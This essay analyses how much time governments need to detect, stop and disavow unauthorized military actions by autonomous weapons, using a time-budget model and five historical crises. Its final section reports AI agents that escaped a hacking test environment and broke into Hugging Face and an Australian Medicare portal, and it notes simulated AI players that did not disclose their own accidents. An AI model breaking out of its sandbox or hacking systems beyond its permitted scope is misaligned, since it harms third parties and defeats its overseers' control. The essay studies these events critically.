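# How Much Time Leaders Have to Detect and Disavow Unauthorized Military Action at Machine Speed

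## What a disavowal has to achieve, and how much time it needs

An armed drone on patrol near a disputed sea border fires on a foreign patrol boat and kills three of the crew. Nobody in the drone's government ordered or authorized the attack. That government now has to find out what its drone has done, stop it, and persuade the neighbouring government that the attack was unintended before the neighbour retaliates.

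Armed forces have always included officers who exceed their orders and equipment that misfires. Governments have usually responded by saying that they did not intend the action and have stopped it, and in past crises they had hours or days to get that message across. Armed forces now want more weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides escalate faster than people can intervene. Others hope to adapt the circuit breaker used in financial markets, a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when a price moves past a set threshold. Both the risk of a flash war and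 the usefulness of a circuit breaker depend on how long a disavowal takes and how long the other side waits.

### Basic terms

An unauthorized action is a use of force or a hostile intrusion that the responsible political or military authority neither ordered nor permitted in advance. Advance permission matters most when software runs the weapon. A commander who sends out a drone with permission to attack any armed boat within a set area of sea for the next six hours has permitted attacks that nobody will approve one by one. An attack within those limits is authorized even if it surprises him, but an attack ten kilometres outside the area or in the seventh hour is unauthorized. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) assumes such limits. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's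 intentions or, if they cannot, to break off or get further input from an operator.

In a disavowal, a government tells the affected state that an action was not intended, and usually promises or proves that the action has stopped.

In an automated engagement, a system selects and attacks a target without needing human approval for that particular attack. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack. If the human is on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person supervising it intervenes, so its engagements are still automated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and that "on the loop" comes closest to its "operator-supervised autonomous"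 weapons. The Department of Defense requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but its definition doesn't specify how many seconds or minutes that allows.

None of these terms is settled. A White House memorandum has given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so its wording may change. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that every condition added to a definition, such as an ability to learn in the field, excludes some systems that plausibly belong, and it favours definitions fitted to a particular purpose. For a question about time, the condition that matters is whether a person must approve the shot after a target is detected. By that test, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, carries out automated engagements just as a drone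 with the latest image recognition does.

The category can also change while the hardware stays the same. According to Just Security, the American manufacturer Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A foreign government that sees such a drone attack its boat has no obvious way to tell which arrangement was in force. If it assumes that a person approved the attack, a claim that nobody did will sound like a lie.

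### Unauthorized, mistaken, denied

If the drone stays inside its box and its six hours but fires on the patrol boat because its software has mistaken the boat for a gunboat on the target list, this is an authorized attack on the wrong target. The government permitted an attack, so it can truthfully say only that it did not mean to hit this boat. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers both this case and the unauthorized one, because it depends on what commanders and operators meant to hit, not on who had permitted what. The difference matters considerably for a disavowal, because admitting "we allowed something like this and got it wrong", rather than saying "we never allowed this", invites the neighbour to ask what else the government has allowed.

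In a false alarm, the side that believes it is under attack is mistaken, for example because its radar shows missiles that do not exist. The accused government has no act to disavow and may not even know that it has anything to deny.

A government can also order an attack, watch the reaction, and then blame a malfunction. Its announcement can match an honest disavowal word for word. Anyone who receives a disavowal therefore has to allow for the possibility that the attack was authorized, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

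Accounts of past close calls tend to mix unauthorized acts with mistakes and false alarms. *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for example, moves within a few lines from the Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022, which India described as an accident, to a missile of uncertain origin that exploded in Poland some months later, and then to the Soviet false alarm of 1983. This mixing does little harm in a study of how to make AI systems dependable. It does more harm to an estimate of how long disavowals take, because India had a launch to disavow in 2022, while the United States had launched nothing in the 1983 case. Each historical case below is therefore labeled by type. Some labels are uncertain because the facts can depend on what the government concerned later chose to admit.

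### What the message can change

A disavowal does not remove legal responsibility. Under *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of draft articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The commission's commentary treats the rule as firmly established and cites the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The articles do not mention weapons that select their own targets, but the navy that launched the drone is plainly an organ of the state. Pleading that the machine was beyond anyone's control would not help much either. The articles excuse a state when an unforeseen event makes compliance impossible, but not if the state's own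 conduct contributed to the situation or the state had assumed the risk. A government that sends out an armed autonomous drone will struggle to show that neither exception applies.

The responsible state's legal obligations closely resemble the contents of a disavowal. It must stop the act if it is still going on, give assurances that it will not happen again if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation, which may include an acknowledgement, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Under the articles, an injured state must normally call on the other state to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures, which creates a pause. But these countermeasures exclude the use of force. An armed reply would have to rest on self-defence, for which the articles set no notice period.

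A disavowal can change the neighbour's estimate of what comes next. If the neighbouring government thinks the attack on its boat is the start of a campaign, it has a reason to strike quickly, before it loses more boats. It can wait for an explanation and a payment if it thinks the attack was a failure that the other side has already dealt with. The disavowal succeeds if it persuades the neighbour of this while the neighbour can still hold its fire.

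### The time budget

Time needed is the time a government takes to get from the attack to that point. It has five terms:

time needed = noticing + identifying + deciding + sending + being believed

Noticing ends when somebody in the government's chain of command knows that the drone has fired. The news may come from the drone's data link or from a complaint by the neighbour's ambassador.

To identify an unauthorized attack, a government must establish that the weapon was its own and that no order or standing permission covered what it did. This can mean investigating many possible failures. The Department of Defense lists human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, spoofing, enemy intrusion into the software or the supply chain, and unanticipated situations. A government can disavow the attack before it knows the cause, but the neighbour will ask, and saying that the investigation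 is still under way is a weak answer.

Deciding includes choosing who speaks and what they admit. Sending ends when the message reaches the person on the other side who controls the reply, which can take longer than reaching that side's foreign ministry.

Being believed is a separate term because a message can arrive and change nothing. The recipient may already assume the act was deliberate, as happened in the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). AI models played the two opposing states in 21 games, and 18 contained at least one accidental escalation. The simulation privately informed each model of its own accidents and prompted it to consider signalling them. No model told its opponent that the act was unintended, and the opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. One opponent noticed that the other side's signals were unreliable but attributed this to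 the other side's character, without considering a mechanical failure. The games cannot show whether a disavowal would have worked, because no model sent one, and language models are a doubtful stand-in for a cabinet. However, the paper connects the result with a bias documented in research on real crises. Being believed is also the only one of the five terms that may have no end, because a government can repeat a true statement for weeks to a neighbour that never accepts it.

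The time needed has to be compared with the time available, which runs from the unauthorized action until the other side makes a reply that it cannot call back. Aircraft on their way to a target can turn round, so the time available lasts until they release their weapons; for a ballistic missile, it ends at launch. The neighbour uses this time to notice the action, identify it and decide how to reply. Both periods start with the drone's first shot, so the budget depends on how fast the neighbour replies, not on how fast the drone chose and hit its target.

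A disavowal prevents retaliation only if the time needed is shorter than the time available.

One job does not fit into the simple sum. Somebody has to stop the drone, and can begin as soon as anyone notices the attack, without waiting to learn whose fault it was. Stopping therefore runs in parallel with identifying, deciding and sending. But it has to finish before the message is credible, since a neighbour will hardly accept "this was an accident" while the accident is still shooting at its boats. With stopping included, the budget becomes

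time needed = noticing + the longer of (identifying + deciding + sending) and (stopping) + being believed

In an invented example, noticing takes 5 minutes, identifying 20, deciding 30, sending 10 and being believed 25, and the neighbour's irrevocable reply comes after 100 minutes. If the operator can switch the drone off within 10 minutes, stopping it adds nothing to the time needed, which is 90 minutes, and the disavowal works with 10 minutes to spare. If the radio link is down and stopping the drone takes 90 minutes, the time needed rises to 120 minutes and the message comes too late, even though the government has handled it as fast as before. If the link works but the reply comes after 4 minutes, the government has not yet noticed the attack, and a better hotline would make no difference.

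Real governments do not work through the steps in the sum in order. A leader can telephone the neighbour at once, before the inquiry has established anything, and ask it to hold fire while both sides investigate. This early message is less convincing than a full disavowal, but it may persuade the neighbour to delay its reply, which lengthens the time available. The sum is therefore best read as the time needed for a full disavowal.

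### Preventing a reply and ending an exchange

A disavowal is still useful if it arrives after the neighbour has retaliated by sinking one of the first country's ships. It gives both governments an explanation that lets them stop: the first attack was an accident, the reply was what anyone would have done, and neither side is pursuing a campaign. Stopping is harder by then, because people have died on both sides and there is a second attack to explain. If automated systems are still firing at each other, both governments also have to stop theirs.

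There is some reason to think exchanges do end this way, or at least that they often end. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that rivals often find a way out after one of them has crossed a red line. Its examples include the drone strike by an Iranian-backed group that killed three US soldiers in January 2024 and Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel that April. Neither set off a full-scale war at the time. Both attacks were deliberate, so they are evidence that leaders hold back, not that leaders believe disavowals. The argument also depends on leaders deciding whether and how to respond, and an automated reply removes that decision.

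To prevent an exchange, a disavowal must take effect before the other side's first irrevocable reply. A later disavowal can still help end the exchange, and how much is lost to the delay depends on how much damage the two sides can do in that time. If the first irrevocable reply is a shot at another drone, a disavowal that arrives an hour late may still save nearly everything, but after a nuclear reply there may be little left to save.

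Does automation shorten, lengthen or leave unchanged each of the five terms in the time needed, and the parallel work of stopping the action? How does it change the time available?

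## How long leaders took in past crises

Five incidents between 1962 and 2022 give a rough baseline for these terms when people handle every step. The governments involved had hours or days to explain themselves, but the incidents don't prove that they avoided war by doing so. Of the five governments with something to explain, only Israel's apologized on the day of the act. Iran's denied everything for days, and the Soviet government is not known to have told Washington before the Cuban settlement that a Soviet commander had exceeded his orders.

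### The U-2 over Cuba, 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island and monitored it with U-2 spy planes. On 27 October Soviet troops shot one down, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky (1962), told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that this happened at 18:20 Moscow time, which was 11:20 a.m. in Washington. JFK+50's history blog post *Black Saturday, October 27, 1962* (2012) gives the time as 11:19 a.m.

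The shot was unauthorized, but it was close to what Moscow had approved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his sites, and Khrushchev and Malinovsky had approved. That permission did not cover firing on a lone reconnaissance plane. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, mildly reprimanded Pliyev at 16:00 on 28 October, telling him he had been "too hasty" because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba had been emerging.

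Malinovsky's written report to Khrushchev is timed at 10:45 on 28 October, 16 hours and 25 minutes after the shot. Khrushchev may have heard earlier by word of mouth, so this is an upper limit on how long the news took to reach him.

On 23 October, Kennedy had approved a plan for a reprisal, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If hostile fire hit a U-2, his officials expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible. Kennedy kept the decision for himself. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could make it only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. Aircraft on alert could destroy such a site within two hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National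 Security Council*.

At 14:03, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, an officer told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, that the U-2 was 30 to 40 minutes overdue. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, confirmed the loss during an ExComm meeting that began at 16:00. He read out a report that the wreckage was on the ground and the pilot was dead, and called for an air attack the next day on the site responsible.

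The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that by then Kennedy had already chosen to wait. He knew that several planes had come under fire over Cuba, but said that the government would decide how to return fire the next day, once it knew whether the attacks were continuing and what answer U Thant, the UN's acting Secretary-General, had obtained from the Soviets. He did not bring the decision forward when the loss was confirmed. At 21:00 he said more firmly that American aircraft should take out the missile sites if reconnaissance planes came under fire the next day and he knew the result of U Thant's talks. At the same meeting, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he withheld approval from a draft message to Khrushchev about the shootdown.

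Kennedy's condition partly served the purpose of a disavowal. Waiting risked another crew, but it let him find out, without relying on Soviet statements, whether one commander had fired rashly or the Soviets had adopted a new policy of shooting at American planes. A rash shot was unlikely to recur once the commander's superiors heard of it, while a new policy would become apparent the next morning.

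He had some help from his generals. When Taylor asked the service chiefs that evening whether to hit a single missile site, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force replied that this would invite retaliation for little gain. General Earle Wheeler of the Army feared that Khrushchev might launch one of his missiles. Both men wanted a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday 29 October, which is partly why they no longer backed the small reprisal planned on 23 October.

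If the plan had needed no presidential decision, the reprisal would have been over by 20:30, since Taylor was back at the Pentagon with word of the loss by 18:30 and the aircraft needed up to two hours. At 20:30 in Washington it was 03:30 in Moscow, more than seven hours before the time on Malinovsky's report to Khrushchev. Khrushchev would have had to disavow the shootdown when, judging by the documents' dates and times, he might not yet have heard about it.

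Khrushchev didn't disavow it later either. On the night of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American military was demanding to return fire. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) records that Dobrynin interrupted him to ask what right American planes had to be over Cuba at all. The next day, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev thanked President Kennedy for his sense of proportion and complained about American overflights.

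Khrushchev wrote to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, that the Cubans had shot down the plane (letter in the University of Maryland Digital Archive). Malinovsky's report that morning had named the Soviet missile regiment that fired. Castro's reply, *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* (1962), defended Cuba's anti-aircraft measures. Khrushchev had either misunderstood who fired or preferred to blame an ally. Either way, he was not about to tell Kennedy that a Soviet commander had acted without orders.

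The two governments reached their settlement on 28 October, about a day after the shootdown. Washington did receive an indirect sign of restraint. On 29 October the CIA director told ExComm of evidence that Cuban forces had orders not to fire on American planes unless the planes fired first, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

### The U-2 over Chukotka, the same day

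Also on 27 October, US Air Force Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The mission was authorized, but on the way back he made a navigational error and flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East. His plane was unarmed, but Soviet air defence crews could not be sure of that and sent up fighters. The American fighters that went to escort Maultsby home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, according to HistoryNet.

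Here the armed forces noticed long before the leaders did. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the flight, knew where Maultsby was because it had tapped into the Soviet tracking network, a source it was keeping secret. Yet an hour and a quarter passed before anyone told Kennedy or McNamara that the plane was missing, according to the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified records. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* puts the delay at 90 minutes. According to Vanity Fair, McNamara left a meeting with the Joint Chiefs at 13:41 to alert Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and his call reached Kennedy at 13:45. By then Maultsby was gliding, having shut down his engine at 13:28 because he was so short of fuel. The American leaders could do little about the flight itself, but McNamara cancelled air-sampling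 missions worldwide and recalled another plane already in the air.

The Americans could easily identify the act because they knew whose plane it was and what its mission had been. Kennedy could have sent an explanation that afternoon. At the 16:00 meeting, Rusk predicted that the Soviets would protest loudly, and Kennedy decided not to publicize the incident but to be ready to respond if the Soviets did. The Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) records the same decision.

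Khrushchev raised the flight in his letter of 28 October. Kennedy's reply the same day (copy hosted by UMBC) was close to a model disavowal. He gave the plane's purpose and route, described the pilot's error and radio call for help, expressed regret and promised precautions against a repeat. But he sent it about a day after learning of the intrusion, and only because Khrushchev had complained. By then, Khrushchev had already agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Neither of the two U-2 incidents supports the idea that a prompt disavowal kept the peace.

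### USS Liberty, 8 June 1967

On the fourth day of the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and killed 34 people aboard. Israel said it had mistaken the ship's identity. If so, this was an authorized attack on the wrong target.

A torpedo hit the ship at 08:30 Washington time, and the news reached the Pentagon's command centre by telephone 41 minutes later, at 09:11, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1967). The first reports described three unidentified gunboats, and the US Sixth Fleet declared the attackers hostile without knowing whose they were. It ordered two aircraft carriers, *America* and *Saratoga*, to send eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the ship, and told the pilots to stay clear of land. The order appears in the Jewish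 Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a collection of State Department documents. The fleet expected the aircraft to take off at 09:45 and reach the ship 90 minutes later.

The first American aircraft could therefore have opened fire at about 11:15, so Israel had two hours and 45 minutes after the torpedo hit to identify itself as the attacker. Much of that time was due to the distance the aircraft had to fly. No American aircraft attacked Israeli forces.

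Israel apologized the same day. Its ambassador, Avraham Harman, wrote to Rusk with an apology and condolences, and its foreign minister telegraphed the government's regret, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. These messages establish the date of the apology but not the hour when Israel's leaders learned what their forces had done.

The Americans did not fully accept Israel's explanation. On 10 June Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, told Harman of great concern over an incident "for which we can find no satisfactory explanation", according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Despite its doubts, Washington did not retaliate. It had little reason to expect a friendly country to attack its ships again, and that mattered more than whether it believed every detail. The Soviet Union could not have counted on the same leniency in 1962.

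### Flight 752, 8 January 2020

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterstrike and put its air defences on their highest alert, but it left most of its airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran at 06:12. Within three minutes, a missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired at it, and all 176 people on board died.

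The sequence, from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which draws on Iran's own investigation and on classified intelligence, ran as follows:

- 06:13:56: the operator classed the aircraft as a threat.
- 06:14:19: he tried to report it to his coordination centre, according to Iran, but the message did not get through.
- 06:14:39: he fired the first missile.
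- 06:15:09: he fired a second.
- 06:18:23: the aircraft hit the ground.

On this timeline, the operator took 43 seconds to fire after classifying the aircraft as a threat, and waited 20 seconds for an answer. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told the press that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. The figures may measure different things, and Hajizadeh had a reason to make the time sound short.

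The shootdown was a mistake and, by Iran's account, unauthorized. The crew had not realigned their launcher with north after moving it, so it was 105 degrees out and an airliner climbing away from Tehran looked like a cruise missile flying towards the city. According to Iran's report, quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*, an operator who cannot reach the centre and receives no order to fire is not authorized to fire. A working link to the centre might have prevented the shot, because the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier, as Janes pointed out, and could have recognized the error.

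The Canadian investigators could not confirm that the operator tried to call. They thought an overloaded network or overworked staff could plausibly have kept a message from getting through. Hajizadeh had suggested jamming as a possibility, but they found no evidence of it. They knew of nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, but they objected to putting all the blame on him, since senior officials had placed missile units on high alert beside a working airport.

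Civilian controllers heard about the missiles almost at once from another airliner's pilot, who had seen them in the air. It is unclear when Iran's top leaders learned the truth. Officials blamed an engine fire on the first day, while a military spokesman called reports of a missile "ridiculous". The head of civil aviation was still certain on 10 January that no missile had hit the plane. Meanwhile, Canada confronted Iran with its intelligence on 9 January, and journalists authenticated a video of a missile exploding. Iran then admitted "human error", on the evening of 10 January according to the Canadian report, so the denials lasted between two and a half and three days.

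None of the countries that lost citizens on the flight was preparing to attack Iran. Iran did fear an attack by the United States, but the United States had lost no citizens on the flight. The incident therefore shows how long a government may take to admit an act when only outside evidence compels it to, but not how long an injured rival would wait before retaliating.

### The BrahMos missile, 9 March 2022

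At 18:43 on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defence centre picked up a fast object over Indian territory that then turned towards Pakistan. It was a BrahMos cruise missile that India had fired by accident. It carried no warhead, and it came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu without killing anyone.

Nobody in India had ordered the launch. The BrahMos missile appears to have no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, so India could not stop it once it was in the air. India could only tell Pakistan what was coming and that no more missiles would follow.

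India's defence ministry did not publicly explain the accidental BrahMos launch until 11 March 2022, about two days after it happened and a day after Pakistan's military had described it in public. In its statement, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022), the ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the launch "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, complains that India neither informed Pakistan at once, as a 1991 agreement on airspace violations requires, nor used the military hotline between the two countries. It is unclear when India's leaders first knew of the launch, but they must have learned of it from Pakistan's public account on 10 March at the latest.

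Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, noted that Pakistan held its fire even though it had no explanation from India for those two days. Its reasons can only be inferred. The missile was alone and hit nothing of value, so no attack was in progress by the time anyone could have proposed a reply. A missile with a warhead that landed on an air base would have made restraint much harder.

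Pakistan asked afterwards whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile, the EurAsian Times reported. India first blamed a malfunction, then human error, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, according to Dawn's *India sacks 3 for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March*. The full technical explanation became public only in 2024, two years after the launch, when the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained plugged in while a convoy was moving it. Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, treats that detail as grounds for suspicion.

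### Who supplied the time

| Incident | Kind of act | When its own leaders knew | When the other side got an explanation | What the other side did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | Unauthorized attack | Within 16 h 25 min | No known disavowal before the settlement, about a day later | Had a reprisal ready; Kennedy put it off |
| U-2 over Chukotka, 1962 | Accidental intrusion, no weapons used | 75 to 90 min after the plane went missing | The next day, after Khrushchev complained | Sent fighters, then complained by letter |
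| USS *Liberty*, 1967 | By Israel's account, authorized attack on the wrong target | Same day, hour unclear | Same day | Ordered armed aircraft to defend the ship |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Mistaken and, by Iran's account, unauthorized | Unclear | After 2½ to 3 days, following denials | Gathered and published evidence |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Accidental launch | Unclear, by the next day at the latest | After about two days | Protested and did not fire |

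In these incidents, leaders usually had time to explain because the injured side held back. Kennedy put off a reprisal he had approved, and Pakistan waited two days without an explanation. The *Liberty* incident comes closest to the standard picture, in which one government explains itself quickly while the other's aircraft are still on their way, but the explanation there went to a friendly government.

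Kennedy could choose how long to wait before responding in 1962, and he extended the wait during a meeting, whereas the neighbour in the invented drone example replied after a fixed number of minutes. But his patience had limits. He expected to decide on the missile sites the next day, the chiefs wanted to attack by the Monday, and McNamara told ExComm that an invasion had become almost inevitable. Khrushchev gave way within a day. If he had held out until Monday, the lack of a disavowal might have mattered a great deal.

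Leaders needed time whether it was explanations or restraint that prevented war, since Kennedy could not have reconsidered a reprisal that had already happened. If explanations prevented war, the obvious things to improve would be detection speed and communications, but if restraint did, the first thing to protect is the injured government's chance to decide against a reply. It needs that chance even if no message ever comes.

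The delays on the responsible side follow the same pattern. In the Chukotka incident, slow reporting caused a delay of 75 to 90 minutes, and Kennedy's choice to stay silent added most of a day. Iran spent days denying a missile strike that another pilot had seen as it happened. The longest measurable delays came from governments' unwillingness to explain themselves. Those that wanted to could do so within hours, as Israel did.

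### The cases that nobody files under close calls

All five incidents ended without a war between the two sides, which is partly why they appear in lists of close calls. An unauthorized attack that does start a war is remembered as the beginning of the war rather than as a close call. In 1931, for example, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, without their government's approval, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. A sample that leaves out such cases will make wronged governments look more patient than they are.

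The lengths of time have the same problem. Suppose that in 100 such incidents, 40 injured governments hit back within an hour and set off a war, while 60 waited for a day or more. Someone who studied only the incidents that ended peacefully would see only the 60 patient governments and conclude that leaders can count on a day. Leaders also didn't run out of time in any of the five cases. Pakistan waited at least two days, but nobody knows how much longer it would have waited. Such observations, which statisticians call censored, give a minimum for each case but no typical value.

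A second bias runs in the opposite direction, because the sample could be missing many quick disavowals that worked. If an officer phones a counterpart across a border to apologize for a stray shot and the counterpart accepts, the incident may never reach an archive. Other incidents are kept secret. The Air Force still classified Maultsby's flight as top secret in 2008, 46 years after it happened. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

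The five cases are also a small and uneven sample. Two of them happened on the same day to the same president, who was trying to settle a nuclear crisis and had reasons to avoid a second fight. One involved friendly countries and another a civilian airliner. Kennedy and Pakistan's leaders held back without a disavowal, which shows that a government can, but the sample is too small to show how often one would. India's government later described the BrahMos launch as more dangerous than its first short statement had implied, telling a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

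## How a government finds out that its own system acted without orders

In 1962 Moscow could ask a general in Cuba about the U-2. If nobody approved the drone's shot at the patrol boat, the drone's government has no such person to ask and must work out what happened from records, many of which the drone itself produced. Someone must notice a trace of the attack, match it to a particular weapon, and compare what the weapon did with what its orders allowed.

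### From a trace to a finding

A government finds out fastest from the drone's report over its data link. If an enemy is jamming the link, the operators may learn nothing until the drone returns with a missile missing. If it never returns, they may have only the neighbour's complaint, which officials will doubt because the neighbour could be exaggerating or hiding its own mistake.

The government then has to establish which weapon fired. The neighbour holds much of the evidence, such as missile fragments and its own radar track, while the government holds the flight plans and the weapons inventory. If drones from several countries were over the same water, neither side's evidence may be enough on its own. The government may need help from the state it has just attacked, which will be reluctant to give it.

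Officials can easily compare an attack with the orders when the orders are narrow. A drone permitted to fire on one named ship has plainly exceeded its orders if it fires on a patrol boat. If standing orders allow attacks on any armed boat in the area, officials have to decide whether the patrol boat's machine gun made it an armed boat, and they may conclude that the attack was authorized even though it horrified the cabinet.

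The comparison also depends on knowing where the drone was. If someone fed the drone false satellite-navigation signals, it could have fired ten kilometres outside its area while recording a position well inside it. The government would then tell the neighbour in good faith that the drone had stayed within its limits, and the neighbour's radar operators would know this was untrue.

### Nine days to trace an attack

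Some unusually detailed timings for these steps come from civilian AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. Without OpenAI intending it, some of them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

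At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, but nothing yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Combining the two companies' records linked the activity to the attack, nine days after the agents first extracted information from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI 2026).

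Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents taking the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

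These warnings show that a correct alert can reach the right people and still change little, though they came before the attack on Hugging Face and so don't count as detecting it. An air force could make the same mistake if a drone strayed over a boundary line and its operators logged a navigation fault, then sent the drone out again the next morning.

### Known in August, disclosed in September

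An owner can detect its system's unauthorized act well before admitting it, as a breach in Australia shows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in UTC), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording it.

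OpenAI found its agent's Medicare breach only because it reviewed old test and training records after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age, the review covered billions of runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

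OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A government that waits until its inquiry is complete to send a first message makes the same choice OpenAI made in August, but has much less time.

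The warning then moved slowly inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed it to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 35 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

OpenAI later reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, which attributes the faster report to new measures, including real-time monitoring of models during tests. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. Even so, the improvement suggests that much of the earlier delay came from OpenAI not monitoring its models and withholding what it knew.

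After the Hugging Face attack, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified at the Sydney hearing that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites, The News International reported.

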